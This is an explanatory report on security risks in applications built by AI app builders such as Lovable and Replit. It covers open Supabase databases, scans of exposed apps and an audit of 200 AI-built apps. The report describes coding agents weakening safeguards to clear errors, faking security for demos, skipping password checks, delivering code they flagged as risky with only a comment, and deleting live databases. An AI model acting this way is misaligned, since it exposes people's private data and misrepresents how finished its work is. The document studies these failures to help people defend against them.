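# Risks of letting AI platforms build and deploy applications

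## What do AI app builders do, and what does the user hand over?

An AI app builder is a hosted service that turns a written request into a running application and publishes it on the web. Examples include Lovable, Replit and Base44. The user describes the application in ordinary language, tries it in a preview, asks for changes and puts it online with a click. A coding agent, which is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands, builds the application.

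Building software this way, with little or no reading of the code, is called vibe coding. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a post on X, which *Word* (O'Toole, 2025), a note to a linguists' mailing list, dates to 2 February 2025. He described a way of working in which one can "forget that the code even exists". *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) notes that he had "throwaway weekend projects" in mind. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, still recommends the technique mainly for disposable software with a limited audience. But many users have built software that holds other people's records.

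### From prompt to public address

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an AI app builder for an app that lets patients book appointments online and shows staff each day's bookings.

The agent first needs a plan, but the request leaves most of it open, including whether the form should ask why the patient is coming, whether a patient can cancel someone else's booking, and how long the clinic keeps old appointments. In a conventional project, a product manager would ask the clinic these questions, and a software architect would turn the answers into a design. An app builder may ask a few questions, but the agent fills the remaining gaps with assumptions. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) treats this as the main difference from older uses of AI in programming, because choices that affect security can arise in the AI's workflow without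 any person explicitly making them.

The agent then writes the code, which has two parts. Browser code runs on the patient's phone or computer and draws the calendar, the form and the buttons. Anyone who opens the page can read this code and alter their copy. Server code runs on a machine that visitors cannot tamper with in this way, so the checks that matter belong there. If the browser code merely hides the "all appointments" button from patients, a patient with some technical skill can still request the full list from the server, which will send it unless it has its own check. The agent decides where each check goes, a decision that an experienced developer would otherwise make and a colleague would usually review. The user may not even pick the model that writes the code. Replit's agent starts on a cheap model and switches to a stronger one when it judges that the task needs it, according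 to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026).

The bookings are normally stored in a hosted database, which runs on a provider's machines and answers requests over the internet. The agent designs the database's tables. Adding a column for the reason for the visit turns an appointment book into a set of health records, which is easy to overlook. The agent also writes the access rules, or leaves them out. Database rules that decide who may read or change each record are called row-level security. In this app, patients should have access to their own bookings, staff to all of them, and visitors who have not logged in to none. Without an AI app builder, a database administrator or server developer would have written those rules and tried to break them.

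Login involves checking who someone is and, separately, deciding what that person may do. The manager can see the identity check working, because a sign-in page appears in the preview, but can't see the rules for what each user may do. A security-minded developer would have decided, before anyone signed up, whether a stranger can create an account and whether a new account is treated as a patient's or a staff member's.

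The parts of an application identify themselves to one another with keys, which are long strings of characters. A public key identifies the app and can be seen by anyone. A secret key grants privileged access, often including the power to ignore row-level security, and must never reach the browser. In a common design, the browser code uses the public key to talk directly to the database. The public key doesn't restrict access, so this design is safe only as long as the row-level rules are correct. In a conventional team, a developer or operations engineer would put the secret key in the server's private settings. If an AI agent mistakenly puts it in the browser code, the app still works in the preview.

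The operations engineer also used to choose the hosting, including the server, its country and its backups. App builders now bundle most of this. Lovable Cloud, launched in September 2025, combines hosting, database, file storage and login, according to Sacra, a firm that profiles private companies. Replit also supplies both the code and the infrastructure to run it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Someone must also decide which files go online. Xie (2026) points out in *VibeGuard* that vibe coders delegate build scripts, packaging rules and deployment settings along with the application itself. Developers who write an exclusion list by hand have to think about what belongs on it, but users of AI tools seldom say what to leave out and may never think about it.

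Finally, the manager deploys the app, which gives it a public address. In a company, a team lead would make this decision, perhaps after a security review. Replit offers a vulnerability scanner that customers can run before they deploy, according to SiliconANGLE. Dataconomy's *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after 200 million funding round* (2025) reports that Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said in late 2025 that the company ran several security checks before a user could deploy, but that users building sensitive applications, such as for banking, had to hire their own security experts. A clinic's patient list seems similarly sensitive, so a manager who chose an app builder to avoid hiring a developer would need to hire a security expert instead.

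The user keeps handing over work after launch. When the clinic wants to add text reminders, the database needs a new column, so the agent writes a migration. This is a script that changes the database's structure and can also alter or delete its contents. Careful teams keep production, the live system with real users and data, separate from a development copy filled with invented patients. They test the migration on the copy and take a backup before a database administrator applies the migration to production. An agent with direct access to production can skip these steps, and agents have deleted live databases.

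The manager may also want bookings to appear in the clinic's calendar. That takes a connector, a link that lets an app or agent read or change data in another service. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists connections to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, the customer database Salesforce and the payment service Stripe. The manager grants access by clicking "allow" on a permission screen in the app builder, whereas an IT administrator would apply the rule of least privilege and give the program only the access its present task needs, which here means one calendar and not the whole mailbox.

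Some tasks are handled by neither the platform nor the user. Deng and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" in which the agent's design depends on the user taking steps such as keeping secret files out of a public code repository or updating vulnerable components, but the user doesn't know these steps exist.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much of this a person gives up varies a great deal, and the risks vary with it.

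In the most limited arrangement, an AI suggests code and a developer reads it before accepting it. Deng and colleagues call this AI-assisted programming, and the developer remains responsible for design and review. Within weeks of Karpathy's post, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) objected that people were calling this "vibe coding" too. The main danger is insecure code, because the developer can miss a flaw in a suggestion that looks right. The developer still runs the commands and holds the credentials, so the AI has little opportunity to damage a database or misuse an account.

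A coding agent in a developer's own environment has that opportunity. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, can edit many files and run commands on the developer's machine, which may also hold credentials for live systems. Once an agent can act, misused credentials and damaged production databases are serious risks, however skilled the developer is. Developers do tend to review the agent's work more than app builder users do. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* reports that the experienced developers it observed kept control of their agents and avoided pure vibe coding. Developers can also leave a supplier more easily, because they usually control the code and the hosting accounts.

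Every risk in the later sections applies when someone who cannot read code uses an AI app builder. The most characteristic is private data open to strangers, because access rules do not show on the screen and nobody involved knows to ask about them. Insecure code is also released without anyone reading it. Vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that the user cannot leave without losing much money, time or function, is strongest here too, since one company may hold the code, the database, the logins and the web address. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* takes up a warning from Fawzy and colleagues, who fear that hype will turn non-programmers into "vulnerable developers" in charge of real software.

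How much a user hands over depends on whether someone competent reads the code and controls what the agent can access, and the product alone does not determine that. A person with no training can run Claude Code and accept everything it writes. An engineer can start in Lovable, copy the project to GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, and take over from there.

Users can now delegate more than writing an app. In November 2026, Replit introduced Missions, in which the user sets a goal, a budget and boundaries, and a group of agents plans, builds and tests to reach the goal (Replit, 2026). One goal Replit suggests is winning a company's first ten paying enterprise customers. A user who sets that goal also delegates decisions about which customers to approach and which of their problems to solve. In Replit's own trial, agents built an in-house monitoring system in two days within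 a $3,000 budget and tested it against performance and reliability goals.

### Why people delegate, and how many do

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people with different levels of programming experience, found broadly similar motives for building software with AI across the groups, but wanting to build something they otherwise could not was most closely associated with non-developers. Novices were more interested in learning. In the literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), 78% of the sources described vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers and 53% as a way to speed up experts, with some describing both. These are shares of publications, so they can't be used to estimate how many users are novices or experts.

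People also use these platforms to save time and money. Forlini reported that Replit's paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month in August 2026. A month of the cheaper plan costs less than an hour of a developer's time in most rich countries. Lovable says a product executive at the American company Nursa built a new product for nursing schools in a weekend, and that a British founder's fashion app saves £25,000 to £30,000 a month. Lovable picked these as favourite stories, so they are evidence that such results happen, but weak evidence of what the typical customer achieves.

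The companies report very large numbers of users and projects. Lovable, which launched in November 2024, said in August 2026 that people had created more than 60 million projects with it and that the apps received over 900 million visits a month. By 19 November, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), the company's head of growth, people were creating 1.2 million new projects a week and the apps were receiving more than a billion visits a month. Bowden's (2026) *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* reports that Replit had 50 million users in March 2026. Base44, which the website company Wix bought in June 2025, had 10 million users in August 2026, up from 2 million the previous November, according to Sacra's *Base44*.

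None of these numbers measures how many working applications have real users. A project can be an experiment that someone dropped after ten minutes. The 900 million monthly visits average 15 for each of the 60 million projects, and since popular apps must take a large share, most projects probably get almost none. User totals are similarly broad. Sacra's *Replit at $106M ARR* reports that in mid-2025 Replit had about 175,000 paying customers among some 40 million users, or fewer than one in 200.

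Even if only a small fraction of these totals is active, that is still a lot of software, and some of it is sensitive. The Next Web lists customer databases, inventory systems, personnel platforms and online shops among the things people build with Lovable. In Lovable's user survey, nearly eight in ten respondents were building a business or a side project they hoped to earn money from.

### The size and speed of 9,041 AI-built applications

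To study the applications that AI tools produce, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project's files. They found 74,800 candidates, and 38,078 remained after they removed trivial, oversized and poorly documented projects. They kept only those in which the AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications.

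The median application has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and about a third have more than 10,000 lines. The median project took 8.39 days from first commit to last, which works out to nearly a thousand lines a day. A trained reviewer could perhaps keep up by spending a good part of each day on it. Activity also comes in bursts. Projects finished within a day had a median rate equivalent to 316 commits per day, compared with 0.58 for projects that took more than 90 days. Deng and colleagues conclude that human review before deployment is unlikely. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but they did not observe whether anyone read the code.

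The filters excluded projects with fewer than 500 lines or ten commits, which raises the median size. Some of the code may also be stock material, because shadcn-ui, one of the most widely used technologies in the collection, is a set of ready-made interface components that developers copy into each project as source code. The collection also misses apps whose owners never put the code on public GitHub, and those owners probably include many of the people with the least technical knowledge.

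Of the 9,041 applications, 1,007 (11.14%) had a working link to a live deployment. The true share of live applications may be higher, since an owner can publish an app without recording its address in the code store. Of the 1,007 with working links, 984 were web applications, and Deng and colleagues audited 200 of these for security flaws.

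## How do AI-built apps end up showing private data to strangers?

AI-built apps expose private data to strangers in two main ways. In some apps, the browser queries the database directly and the access rules are missing or too loose. In others, the platform makes the whole app available to anyone with the address, either by default or because the maker overlooked a setting.

Access to an app and access to its database are controlled separately, so fixing one does not fix the other. If an app has no login and its server fetches records with a secret key, it will show them to every visitor, even if row-level security is set up well. Making an app private does not block database access for someone who has already copied the public key.

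### When the browser queries the database

Most of the evidence on open databases concerns Supabase, a database hosting company. Lovable projects connect to it more often than to any other such service, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. The software blogger Ganglani explains in *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) that Supabase automatically gives each database an API, an interface through which other programs can request data. The app's browser code sends its requests to this API with the public key, which every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase's *Aikido*, a listing for a partner's security scanner, treats this design as expected, with row-level security as the safeguard.

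Suppose the clinic from the earlier example wants patients to be able to write to its staff. The agent creates a table, messages(id, owner_id, text), and two patients use it. (A real owner_id would be a long random string, not a name.)

| id | owner_id | text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anna | Can I move my appointment to Friday? |
| 2 | anna | The rash has come back. |
| 3 | ben | Please don't send letters to my home. |

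When Anna opens her messages, the browser code asks only for hers. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, the request amounts to this:

```sql
select id, owner_id, text from messages where owner_id = 'anna';
```

A stranger with the public key can leave out the last condition:

```sql
select id, owner_id, text from messages;
```

What comes back depends on the access rule.

| Rule on the table | What Anna sees in the app | What the stranger receives |
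|---|---|---|
| None (row-level security is off) | Messages 1 and 2 | Messages 1, 2 and 3 |
| Always true: `using (true)` | Messages 1 and 2 | Messages 1, 2 and 3 |
| Owner only: `using (auth.uid() = owner_id)` | Messages 1 and 2 | Nothing |

If no rule restricts access to the table, the stranger can read every message in it. Ganglani notes that row-level security in Supabase is opt-in, so a table stays exposed until someone turns it on. The stranger may also be able to alter the messages. Rapidevelopers, an agency that publishes a guide to Lovable's database, warns that tables without row-level security are writable as well as readable.

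The always-true rule has the same effect on reading, because every row meets the condition "true". redleg.dev's *Lovable.dev Rescue*, the page of a consultant who repairs Lovable apps, reports regularly finding either no row-level security or a rule like this on every table. The always-true rule is harder to spot because row-level security is on and a policy exists, so an automatic check that looks only for those two things will pass the table.

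The owner rule compares each row's owner_id with auth.uid(), the identity of the logged-in user. The stranger has not logged in, so auth.uid() has no value, the comparison is never true, and the database returns an empty list. If Ben logs in and sends the same unfiltered request, he gets only message 3.

### Why the maker sees no difference

The database returns a row only if it satisfies both the condition in the request and the access rule. Anna's page requests only the rows she owns, so the manager sees the same screen whether there is no rule, a rule that is always true, or a rule that limits Anna to her own rows. But the request's condition comes from the browser, where a stranger can change it, and only the access rule is outside the stranger's control.

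Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem either. The manager might log in as a patient, write a message and see it appear, but this works under all three rules. Opening the app in a private browser window brings up the same sign-in page under all three. Even a second test account shows nothing wrong, as long as the browser code adds the filter. To find the problem, the manager would have to send the database an unfiltered request without logging in, and someone who has never heard of row-level security has no reason to try that.

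Turning on row-level security without writing a policy is a mistake that does show on the screen. The database returns no rows to anyone using the public key, so even Anna's own messages disappear. The data is safe, but the app looks broken. The manager will probably tell the agent that messages aren't loading, and the agent can make them load with either the owner rule or the always-true rule. The preview doesn't show which rule the agent chose.

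Real apps also need more than the owner rule. The clinic's staff must read every patient's messages, which the owner rule hides from them. The safe fix is to add a second rule that recognises staff accounts. An always-true rule also gets the staff page working and is simpler to write, but it doesn't check who is reading the messages.

According to Rapidevelopers, Lovable typically writes basic row-level security for data that belongs to a user, but vague requests produce vague or missing rules. For example, "Let patients send us messages" is vague because it leaves out who may read the messages.

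An app can expose private data even with row-level security turned on, because row-level security controls access to rows and not columns. *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026), by Abbi Labs, which sells security scans for AI-built apps, points out this limit. Many apps let everyone read a table of user profiles so that names and pictures can appear next to posts. If the same table also holds email addresses or phone numbers, anyone who can read the table can request those too, even if no page displays them. Abbi Labs recommends moving the private columns to a separate table in which users can read only their own row.

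This mistake is easy to make when people add to an app by chatting with an agent. The manager asks the agent to store a phone number for each patient, the agent adds a column to the existing profiles table, and a rule written for names and pictures now covers phone numbers too. The same limit applies to edits. Unless something else restricts the columns, a rule that lets users edit their own row lets them edit every column in it, including one that holds their account balance or marks them as staff.

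### Apps that anyone can open

An app can also show private data to anyone who visits its address, without any trick. The clinic's manager might build a page of the day's bookings for the reception desk, skip the login because only three colleagues will use it, and send them the link. If the platform makes apps public by default, that page is on the open web.

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access reported on such apps. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*) that the team found them while researching "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI tools by employees. Red Access found that some of the platforms made apps public unless users changed the setting, and that Google and other search engines had indexed many of them. An app whose maker shared the link with only a few colleagues may therefore appear in a stranger's search results.

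Accounts differ on how many apps the firm found to contain sensitive data. Axios reports that about 5,000 of 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, a web hosting company, contained sensitive corporate data. TheRouter's *AI-Coded Apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 Expose Corporate Data on Open Web*, a news summary, reports more than 5,000 apps without authentication or other security, of which about 40%, or roughly 2,000, contained sensitive information. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, agrees with Axios, but its summary is AI-generated and is weak corroboration. The apps with sensitive data make up about 1.3% of the 380,000 assets by Axios's count and 0.5% by TheRouter's.

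The individual cases are better evidence than the totals because Axios checked several itself. It viewed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers, and an internal app listing a health company's active clinical trials in the UK. Red Access described a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and another app with conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Some of the apps went offline within days, after Axios or the researchers notified the companies, which suggests the owners had not meant them to be public.

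Other finds were much less serious, such as a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, with hotel and dinner reservations. Red Access also found phishing sites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America and FedEx, though these were meant to be public.

Lovable and Base44 both told Axios that they could not check the findings because Red Access had not given them the apps' addresses. Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public or private and that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior". That is true, but it does not answer the complaint about defaults, since a user who never opens the settings page gets whatever the company chose. Masad took a stricter view in 2025, when the apps in question came from his rival Lovable, telling Semafor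 that a tool that makes deployment easy should also "make it hard to accidentally expose sensitive data".

Some platforms have changed how they handle visibility. Lovable said that for a long time it had made users' projects and their chats with the AI public by default, The Stack reports. Grok Build, the app builder from Elon Musk's company xAI, became available on every Grok plan on 19 August 2026, and xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) shows published apps with their own web links. A day later, Grok let users choose between private, team-only and public access, according to *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (2026), a post on the blog of the retailer Basenor. The post describes the earlier controls as limited. This choice helps people who know that their app needs restricted access, but a private default would also protect people who don't know, such as the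 clinic's manager.

### What scans of open databases have found

Researchers can scan many apps for open databases because each app's browser code contains the public key, which a program can try automatically. A successful request proves that a stranger can read the data, but this isn't a leak if the data is meant to be public. A shop, for example, wants everyone to read its product list, so an always-true rule is correct for that table. Even when the data is private, a scan shows only that someone could have taken it. Published counts differ greatly in how far they separate private data from public data.

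The first widely reported scan took place in 2025. Slashdot's *The Hottest New Vibe Coding Startup May Be a Sitting Duck* describes a study by Replit employees which found that 170 of 1,645 Lovable-created apps (10.3%) exposed sensitive information, including names, email addresses, financial data and API keys. API keys are secret codes that let a program use a paid service, and a thief could use them to run up charges. Plushcap, an aggregator of company blogs, names Matt Palmer as the discoverer and reports 303 open endpoints, the addresses at which an app's data can be requested, or a little under two per affected app.

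The researchers worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable and stood to gain from the result. But the test was simple to repeat, and later scans by unrelated firms found the same fault. The choice of apps is a bigger problem for generalising. Several social media posts collected in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page on the flaw by the security company Intruder, describe the 1,645 apps as coming from Lovable's public showcase. Showcased apps may be more polished than average, or may hold more real data because more people use them, so the rate across all Lovable apps could be higher or lower. TechRadar later wrote of "Lovable's 1,645 apps", as if the sample included every app built on the platform.

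The scan led to an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. CVE-2025-48757 covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and describes row-level security so weak that attackers could read or write any table of the generated sites without logging in. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, because an attacker needs only an internet connection and no mistake by the victim, and because the possible loss of confidentiality is severe. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers accept responsibility for their own apps' data.

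A CVE entry normally concerns software that the supplier can fix and users can update. Here the fault lay in each database's access rules. An improved Lovable could write better rules for new apps, but someone still had to repair the old ones. Lovable added a security scan, but according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, a blog post by the software vendor Superblocks, it did not test whether a policy kept strangers out. A rule that let everyone in could therefore pass the scan.

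The largest count comes from the security company UpGuard, which published its results on 23 September 2026. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* summarises the method. UpGuard listed about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, using Google's Chrome UX Report and BuiltWith, which tracks the technologies websites use. It then used each site's public key to request a table named "users". It found 16,326 databases with tables anyone could read, about 5.4% of the sites, and 9,104 of those databases held personal data.

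Asking for "users" is a sensible way to look for private data, since a table with that name usually describes people. But a test confined to that name would miss the clinic's messages table, so the true number of open databases is probably higher. The count may also include apps built without AI, because professional developers use Supabase too and UpGuard selected sites by their database, not by how people had built them. Four days later, Antipov (2026) blamed AI for more than 16,000 cases, apparently UpGuard's, in a Russian news item titled *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to lock the database").

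Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, looked specifically at AI-built apps in an investigation with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that came out in early November 2026. KIberblick and Ganglani describe the work. The firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 and found 159,041. It examined the 34,545 that used Supabase.

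Of these, 24,664 (71% of the apps examined) sent database records to the browser when the page first loaded, without requiring a login. This is weak evidence of leaks, because a restaurant's menu or a blog's articles would count. The researchers then used the same public key to make further read-only requests. They found email addresses in 10,560 tables belonging to 7,403 sites, or 30% of the 24,664.

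Crissy Field warns against treating the 30% as a leak rate, because some of the addresses are public contact addresses and some are test data. The firm also says that projects found in Common Crawl are not representative of all Lovable apps. Common Crawl archives public web pages, so it probably misses apps that nobody links to, which may include many internal tools. KIberblick notes that Crissy Field sells security reviews. The firm therefore benefits from alarm about the problem, but its caveats make its own numbers look less dramatic.

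To estimate how many apps exposed private data, the researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts apps by what their data appears to contain. It labelled about 4,000 apps sensitive with at least 85% confidence. Ganglani gives this as 15.9% of all the Lovable apps that used Supabase, but 4,000 is only about 12% of those 34,545 apps. The 15.9% figure fits the 24,664 apps that sent records on loading. The 85% is the classifier's own confidence in its labels, so it does not show how many of the 4,000 apps exposed private data.

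KIberblick's examples include more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. Few owners would publish passport numbers on purpose. The totals cover only what the researchers retrieved, and they did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger. The researchers also left out apps that use Lovable's own built-in database, according to Ganglani. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have exploited the weakness for at least a year, which does not mean that they took anything.

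These percentages cannot show whether the problem is growing or whether Lovable apps are worse than others, because each scan used a different test. The 2025 scan counted sensitive information in showcased apps, UpGuard asked for one table name on a broad set of sites, and Crissy Field searched many tables for email addresses. KIberblick also reports that in May 2026 Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. Helm's figure is about nine times UpGuard's, but differences in the samples and in what counts as "open" could explain much of the gap. A fair comparison would run the same test on AI-built and conventionally built apps of similar age and purpose. The scans do establish that the fault is common, affects thousands of apps, and can be exploited by people without special skills.

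### From reading data to changing it

Scans usually check only whether a stranger can read an app's data, but a stranger may also be able to change or delete it. TechRadar reports that the security researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had showcased. The app exposed more than 18,000 user records, including those of teachers and students from major universities and schools. Its access checks were so weak that a stranger could read every user's data, delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk email to users.

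Each of these actions needs its own protection. In the clinic's app, a correct rule for reading messages would not stop a stranger from deleting them if the deletion rule allowed everyone. Credit balances need particular care because even legitimate users should be able to see their own balance but not change it. Server code normally sends bulk email, so that code must check who is asking. Fixing only the reading rule would stop the exposure of student records but leave the accounts open to sabotage.

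Exposed data can also give strangers access to other accounts. Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, leaked 1.5 million tokens, according to one of the social media posts that Intruder collected. A token is a string that a program presents in place of a password, so a stranger who copies one can generally act as its owner until someone cancels it. After correcting the database rule, the operator also has to cancel the exposed tokens and issue new ones, because the copies still work.

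### Supabase's new default

Supabase changed its defaults for new tables on 30 October 2026. According to Abbi Labs, new tables are no longer available through its API by default. KIberblick describes the stricter settings as applying to new projects, but both say existing tables keep the access they had.

The change works because a request from the browser has to pass two checks. The database first checks whether users of the public key may access the table, then uses row-level security to decide which rows they get. Supabase used to grant the first permission automatically, so if an agent created a table without setting up row-level security, the table was open to anyone with the public key. Now the agent or a person has to grant that permission.

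If the clinic's agent creates the messages table under the new default and does nothing more, both the stranger's request and Anna's fail. The manager sees in the preview that the page doesn't work, whereas before the mistake was invisible. This is an improvement, but the agent may still fix the page badly. It has to open the table to make the page work, and if it does so without row-level security, or with a rule that is always true, the stranger again receives all three messages. The new default also doesn't protect apps that show private data on a page anyone can open.

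Supabase had a practical reason to leave existing tables unchanged. Its changelog, which Abbi Labs links to, labels the new default a breaking change, meaning one that can make working software fail. If Supabase had also removed access to existing tables, apps that read those tables from the browser would have stopped working, including those with correct rules. Supabase also can't easily tell which tables are open by mistake, because a product catalogue and a list of patients can have the same settings.

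UpGuard and Crissy Field collected their data before 30 October, so the open tables they found remain open unless someone has since closed them. KIberblick advises owners to turn on row-level security for every table, write rules that limit users to their own entries, and then test the app with an account that should have no access. The clinic's test should include requesting the whole messages table without the filter, both from such an account and without logging in, because the app's own pages look the same whether the table is open or closed.

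## How often is the generated code insecure, and what reduces the flaws?

A database open to strangers is unusually easy to detect from outside. Other security flaws, such as a login that accepts any password, are easier to find by reading the code. Deng and colleagues used AI auditors to review the code of 200 live web applications from their collection and checked the results by hand. They found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of the applications (91%).

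### An audit of 200 live applications

The 200 applications are a random sample of the live web applications among the 9,041 AI-built projects that Deng and colleagues found. They identified the projects by traces such as a folder named `.claude` or a Lovable tag in a page's code. They attributed code to an AI by marks in the commits, such as a line that names Claude as co-author.

Two coding agents audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. One was GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and the other was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. The researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that the AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the vulnerable code and tried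 a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers separately examined each remaining candidate in the code and on the site, and counted only the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable.

These steps make false alarms unlikely, but the auditors could still have missed flaws. To check, two outside security researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the reports, and they found no flaws that the auditors had missed. A sample of 20 is small, so Deng and colleagues say only that the miss rate is probably below 15%. They also ran the auditors on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice site, and the auditors found 95.7% of the known flaws.

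The two researchers rated 18.5% of the flaws critical, 47.3% high and 9.4% low. The median affected application had six flaws. Applications with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4 flaws, compared with 2.1 for those with up to 5,000 lines, but the smaller ones had almost four times as many flaws per thousand lines.

Three categories account for 60% of the flaws. The largest is broken access control, in which the app does not properly check whether a user has permission for a request. It accounts for 339 flaws and affects 64% of the applications. Missing database rules can cause it, but 77% of these flaws were in server code. In the clinic's app, for example, the server might send any patient's booking to anyone who changes the booking number in a request.

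Injection is the next largest, with 199 flaws in 54% of the applications. It happens when an app treats text from a visitor as code. If the clinic's booking page has this flaw, a stranger can type a short program into the "reason for visit" box, and it runs in the receptionist's browser when the day's bookings appear. Authentication failures, meaning missing or ineffective checks of who someone is, account for another 176 flaws in 51.5% of the applications.

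The sample contains only open-source projects, so private business apps may be more or less secure. Claude Code built some of the applications and was also one of the auditing agents, so it may have missed the kinds of flaws it tends to introduce. The Copilot audits and human reviews partly guard against this. Deng and colleagues found a similarly high share of applications with flaws when they analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately.

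### Eight ways the flaws arise

For each flaw, two of the researchers read the code, its history and any surrounding comments to work out how the flaw arose. They identified eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Flaws | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent leaves out a necessary safeguard that nobody asked for | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds in a shortcut that suits a demonstration, such as fake encryption | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
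| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a safeguard in one place but not in others that need it | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent weakens a safeguard to make an error go away | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user does not know about | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent marks a shortcut as temporary and never returns to it | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
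| Hallucination | Security code relies on something that does not exist | 13 (1.1%) | Not reported |
| Insecure instructions | The agent follows an unsafe written instruction | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

More than half of the flaws are missing safeguards that the request didn't spell out. For example, "Let patients cancel their appointments" implies that nobody else can cancel them, and a developer would probably read it that way. But the cancel button works in the preview whether or not the code checks whose appointment it is.

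Forgotten obligations are rarer but more often serious. In one live application, the sign-in code amounted to this (shortened and reworded here):

```js
const user = await findUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: check the password once the database stores one
logIn(user)
```

The agent had postponed the password check because the database had no password column yet. It never added the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

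One project's guide for its coding agent included an insecure instruction to put a secret OpenAI key in the code and "protect" it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places. The agent followed the instruction. A stranger can undo this cipher in minutes and use the key to run up charges on the owner's account.

The count of nine insecure instructions is probably too low, because Deng and colleagues could identify one only if the project's files preserved it. Most people give their instructions in a chat that never reaches GitHub, so some flaws in other rows may also have come from users' instructions.

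### Replaying 70 of the flaws

To find out what reduces the flaws, Deng and colleagues took 70 of them and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The 70 flaws cover every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce.

In the baseline, the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model at the time, and received a short request like one a non-expert would write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. None of the requests mentioned the flaw. With three attempts per configuration, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs, or 210 for each configuration.

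| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security skill | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

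A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work, in this case making code secure. Both the skill and the production request cut the rate by more than half. They differed by only two runs, which is too few to tell which is better. The stronger model did no better than the baseline, with one more failure in 210 runs. Each configuration changed only one thing, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining the skill with the production request would reduce the flaws further.

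The detailed request had the worst result. Deng and colleagues interpret the agents' logs as showing that technical instructions led the agents to follow the specification literally and use less of their own judgement about security. This matters for users who try to sound professional by pasting in technical instructions they don't fully understand.

The best remedy also varied with the type of failure. The production request lowered the return rate for hidden security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. The security skill left the rate for forgotten obligations unchanged at 28.6%. For insecure instructions, the production request seemed to increase failures, but that result rests on three failures in 12 runs instead of one.

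The same request could also produce secure code on one attempt and insecure code on another. This happened within three attempts for 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, so a user who once got secure code from a certain wording can't rely on getting it again.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had named the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. Lack of knowledge therefore does not explain all of the failures. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk block the agent from finishing the task. For users who don't read code, that would help more than a code comment.

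The experiment tested only whether the original flaw returned. An agent could avoid that flaw but introduce a different one, so code without the original flaw was not necessarily secure.

### How the risk adds up

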